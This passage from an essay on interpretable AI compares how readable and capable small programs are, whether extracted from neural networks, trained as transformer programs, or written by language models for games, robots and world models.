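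However, a restriction hurts only if it rules out good ways of doing the task. A restriction that builds in something the task needs can make a model both more readable and more capable. For example, Verma and colleagues' search found no program that could finish a lap until they gave it a template built around PID controllers.

### Translating a trained network into code

An alternative is to train a network first and translate it afterwards. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this automatically with a system called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers called the hidden state. MIPS has four steps:

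1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest one that does the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights, for instance by rounding those within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden state at every step. If the recorded values form tight clusters, label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. List which label follows from each combination of label and input, and search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the list.

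For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The resulting program adds the numbers column by column, as children learn to at school. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to show that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, not just those in the test data.

Another task was to output the sum of the last five numbers in a list. The researchers print two programs for it, one made without the simplification in step 2 and one with it. Both keep five variables, and x is the next number in the list:

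| | Without simplification | With simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of a, b, c, d, e | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output, from the new values | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

Given 3, 1 and 4, both programs output 3, 4 and 8. They are almost the same length, but only the code on the right makes it clear that the program remembers five numbers and adds them. Translating a network into a few lines of code is therefore not enough to make it legible.

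MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, solved 30 when given examples of the inputs and outputs, but failed 13 that MIPS solved. A current language model would probably do much better. The benchmark also favoured MIPS, because the researchers left out every task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

MIPS could translate a network that added binary numbers, but not networks that added numbers in bases 3 to 7. It also failed to find a program that returns the largest number seen so far, although a programmer can write one in a line or two. Some networks had hidden states that were too noisy to label correctly. Others used continuous quantities, so they had no separate states to label. A short program for a task may therefore exist even when nobody can extract it from a network that does the task.

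### Networks trained to become programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) imposes the restriction while training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in a text. In the paper's version, each part of the network reads a few named variables, applies a discrete rule to them and stores the result as a new variable. After training, software converts the network into a Python program that behaves identically.

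They tested the method on seven small tasks. The inputs had at most 16 symbols in the bracket tasks and at most 8 in the others. These were the best programs for each task, before and after software removed redundant code:

| Task | Output symbols correct | Lines of code | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count the symbols that occur equally often | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
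| Sort | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |

A programmer can reverse a list in one line. Friedman and colleagues give a three-statement solution that uses their network's own operations and works for lists of any length, but the learned program has 713 lines. The paper's line counts include some library functions, but these account for at most 160 lines, the total length of the shortest program.

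To find out why training missed the short solution, the researchers used a version of the task with up to 16 symbols. From a random start, training reached only about 24% accuracy. When they set by hand what each part of the network read and how the attention parts matched positions, training filled in the rest and reached 99.9% in two of three runs. The learned programs are therefore long because the search is difficult as well as because the task is.

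Ordinary transformers did better than the learned programs on most tasks, and the gap grew as the tasks got harder. When the researchers doubled both the maximum length and the number of different symbols, the gap exceeded 50% in the worst case. The learned programs did better on the two counting tasks, possibly because the researchers had built in a counting operation. This is what we would expect if restrictions help when they fit the task.

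Friedman and colleagues also trained a program to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The program scored 76.1 on a measure that combines how many names a model finds with how often it is right, while an ordinary transformer scored 70.5. However, much of what the program learned is in a table that gives each of 10,000 words four codes, or 40,000 entries. For example, "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match" share one of these codes. A reader can discover that a word after "at" is more likely to be a place, but nobody could check the whole table that way. The researchers concede that their programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive".

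### A correct count and a wrong answer

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tried to audit programs of this kind, starting with the simplest task, counting how often each symbol occurs. One program scored perfectly on its test data, but a solver found that it answered "six" when the input was seven 4s. The researchers read the code and saw that the program counted the seven 4s correctly but could not output "seven", because no training example had needed that answer. They added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, all of which answered correctly on all 335,922 possible inputs.

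This is close to an ideal audit, but ranking symbols by frequency was much harder to study. The programs for this task have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, and one program returned 4, 4, 1. For the second place, the program gave each possible answer a score:

| | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from everything except one count of 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
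| Effect of that count | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Final score | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The component correctly counted four 4s, and its code is easy to read. But the program then multiplied this count by learned weights, about −2.1 for answer 3 and −0.4 for answer 4, which reversed the order. A reader can trace the error exactly to this step, but can't tell why the weights have those values or what else would go wrong if someone changed them. Lee and colleagues explained some individual errors but did not recover the full ranking method. A program from a larger network with more suitable training data returned 4, 1, 1 for the same input.

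Solvers also reached their limits on short inputs. For the task of counting symbols that occur equally often, checking inputs of length seven took about 100 minutes, and the check for length eight had not finished after eight hours. The researchers could still run the program on every input of length eight, but this soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer.

Their results also support the claim that pushing a model hard towards symbolic form damages it. Each part of the model starts training as a mixture of possible rules, which the software gradually reduces to one. At one point, a network for addition got 90.5% of problems completely right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2% right. On another task, all five networks were almost perfect before their mixtures were reduced to single rules, but only one of the final programs was.

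### A network with a short program inside

Some networks are easy to translate because they contain little more than a short program. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, to write the weights of a network that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout. Astra had to do this in one reply, without training or running anything. The network played well, with only about 4% of its 20,486 weights nonzero.

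The researchers then had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately translate the network into Python. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. The network ignores the bricks. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

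By contrast, networks trained on these games in the usual way use nearly all their weights, and Goworek and colleagues did not report translating any of them into code. A network built from a short program for the task can be about as easy to audit as the program.

Reading handwritten digits appears to be different. Astra's networks for this task recognised 49.6% of digits on average, while a trained network of the same shape recognised 96.7%. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%. Astra worked without the images, so its low score doesn't prove that no short program can do the task well. But even the average-image method, which has a short procedure, has to store ten pictures of 784 pixels each, and most of its information is in those 7,840 numbers.

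### Policies for games and robots

Programs that choose actions can stay small for some tasks, but other tasks need much larger ones. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), decision trees with at most 8 leaves, the endpoints that each give an action, were enough to cross a small grid safely, while swinging a pole upright and balancing it on a cart required at least 128 leaves.

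Language models can now write such policies directly. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a model write a Python program to play a game, then revise it up to 20 times based on how it played. Their Pong program has 19 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. It predicts the ball's height five time steps ahead by assuming that the ball keeps moving in a straight line. If the paddle is more than 4 pixels above or below that height, the program moves it closer. An earlier version, which moved the paddle toward the ball's current position, scored −8. The revised one scored +18 out of a possible +21.

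A reader can find weaknesses in this program within minutes. It ignores the walls. Suppose the ball is 10 pixels from the top wall and approaches it at 4 pixels per step. The program predicts that in five steps the ball will be 10 pixels beyond the wall, but after bouncing it will be 10 pixels inside, so the prediction is off by 20 pixels. Two of the comments are also misleading. One says the program holds the paddle in the centre when there is no ball, but the code leaves the paddle where it is. The other says the program predicts ten steps ahead instead of five.

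The same method produced a program of about 60 lines for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. At least three of the program's conditions have no effect, because it does nothing whether they hold or not. A reader can see this too, but only by checking each branch.

Ahmed and colleagues compared their programs for six Atari games with neural networks trained for 20 million steps with a standard reinforcement learning method. The programs scored higher on three games and the networks on the other three, including Pong. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) also reports Atari programs that were competitive with deep reinforcement learning after far less training.

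For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues had the language model write only the inputs to a controller, such as the body's tilt, its forward speed and a regular rhythm. A numerical search then fitted a weight for each input-motor pair. The controller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, takes 14 inputs and drives six motors, so it has 84 weights. An auditor can read what each input measures but has to work out how the weights combine them, as with the three formulas for Mountain Car.

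The next table compares these controllers with two results from Kohler and colleagues. The target scores come from Kohler and colleagues' comparison of distilled policies, and the last column shows whether the trees that Kohler and colleagues made with INTERPRETER matched the networks they came from:

| Robot | Controller's score | Target score | Distance travelled | INTERPRETER's trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
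| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 3,000 | 212.6 m | matched |
| Swimmer | 321 | 300 | 12.8 m | matched |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 2,000 | 3.1 m | failed |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 2,000 | 1.5 m | failed |

The versions of the simulator may differ, so the scores and targets are only roughly comparable. Still, two very different kinds of small program succeeded with the same two robots and fell short with the same two others, Walker2d and Hopper. Those two have to stay upright while they move, which may require more complicated control. They also earn a reward for every step they don't fall, so a controller can score over 1,000 while hardly moving the robot. On Humanoid, the most complicated of the walking robots, the controller left the robot 0.44 metres behind where it started.

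Some programs can handle much larger games. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), coding agents wrote programs that play the strategy games StarCraft II and Civilization without calling a language model during play. The StarCraft II programs beat every built-in opponent that plays by the rules, and the newest also beat the strongest one that cheats. The agents investigated particular problems carefully but did little to check the programs they submitted, so an auditor has more to do.

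*AutoHarness* (2026) reports similar success with simpler games. Its programs earned an average reward of 0.870 across 16 one-player text games, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Writing a complete policy for a two-player game was much harder. A program could plan ahead by simulating possible moves, but it would then also need a model of the game.

### Writing the rules and searching for the moves

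A code world model is a program that predicts the result of each action. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025) describes how a language model turns a game's written rules and some sample games into Python. A separate planner uses that code to simulate possible moves and picks a good one. The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, in nine of ten games.

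People have already written down the rules of these games, so an auditor can compare the code with the rulebook and check, for example, that the Connect Four program doesn't allow a piece in a full column. A learned policy is harder to judge because there is usually no rulebook to compare it with. However, the auditor can't tell from the code which move the planner will choose, because that depends on the results of many simulated games.

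*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports world models that predicted every tested move correctly. With a planner, they won 29 games to 1 at Connect Four against the language model that had written them. But as the title suggests, perfect prediction isn't always enough to play well, so an auditor who has confirmed the rules also has to examine the planner.

Code world models do little to settle the dispute between Byrnes and xuan, because they show only that a language model can write a readable model of a small world that people designed. Nobody has a complete set of rules for the real world, and much of what a general model would have to predict, such as how a street looks in the rain, is hard to express as rules.

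### Programs with neural parts

One response is to use code for whatever has clear rules and a neural network for the rest. In *Code World Model* (2026), code keeps track of what exists in a simulated world and what happens to it, while a neural video model draws the result. An auditor could read the code to find out whether a broken window stays broken, but the network determines whether the video shows it as broken.

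The division can also hide a fault where the two parts meet. Ahmed and colleagues' Pong program receives a list of objects that other software has extracted from the screen. If that software misidentified another object as the ball, the program would follow that object, and nothing in its 19 lines would look wrong. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), the programs do the visual estimation themselves, so an auditor can read that part too.

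Even so, code can sometimes guarantee something about the whole system. Chaudhuri describes policies that use a short formula when a condition holds and a neural network otherwise. To verify such a policy, a tool replaces the network with an arbitrary choice. If the system is safe whatever the choice, it is safe with the network too.

Suppose a thermostat program turns the heater off at 28 degrees or above and lets a network decide at lower temperatures. If the heater adds at most one degree per step and nothing else warms the room, a room that starts below 28 degrees will never reach 29. An auditor can establish this without looking at the network, but can't tell from the code whether the network will keep the room comfortable or leave it at 5 degrees.

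In other designs, the code is a less reliable guide to what the system does. PROPEL, which Chaudhuri also describes, adds a network's output to a program's output during training. If the program sets a car's acceleration to 0.3 and the network contributes −0.5, the car brakes, although the program alone would make it speed up. A reader could rely on the code only if the designer had limited the network's contribution. A limit of 0.1 either way, for example, would keep the acceleration between 0.2 and 0.4. PROPEL ultimately avoids this problem by distilling the combination into a program without a network.

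An auditor therefore learns more from reading a hybrid's code when that code constrains the network more. If a short program only passes an image to a network and reports the answer, an auditor can learn almost nothing about the system's behaviour by reading it.

### Where small programs are already enough

Short programs do best when a task has a few meaningful inputs and someone can measure success. Examples include simple controllers, such as those for Pong and HalfCheetah; scoring rules, such as CORELS's list for predicting arrests and the function that assigns jobs in Google's data centres; and data transformations, such as those in Flash Fill. People may still misread these programs or approve faulty ones, but they can read them in full and test them with little effort.

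In several of these uses, the main alternative to the program is handwritten code. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had language models write rules for deciding which web data to keep in a cache. Some of these rules outperformed established ones on standard test data. The researchers also generated network congestion-control rules that can run directly in the Linux kernel.
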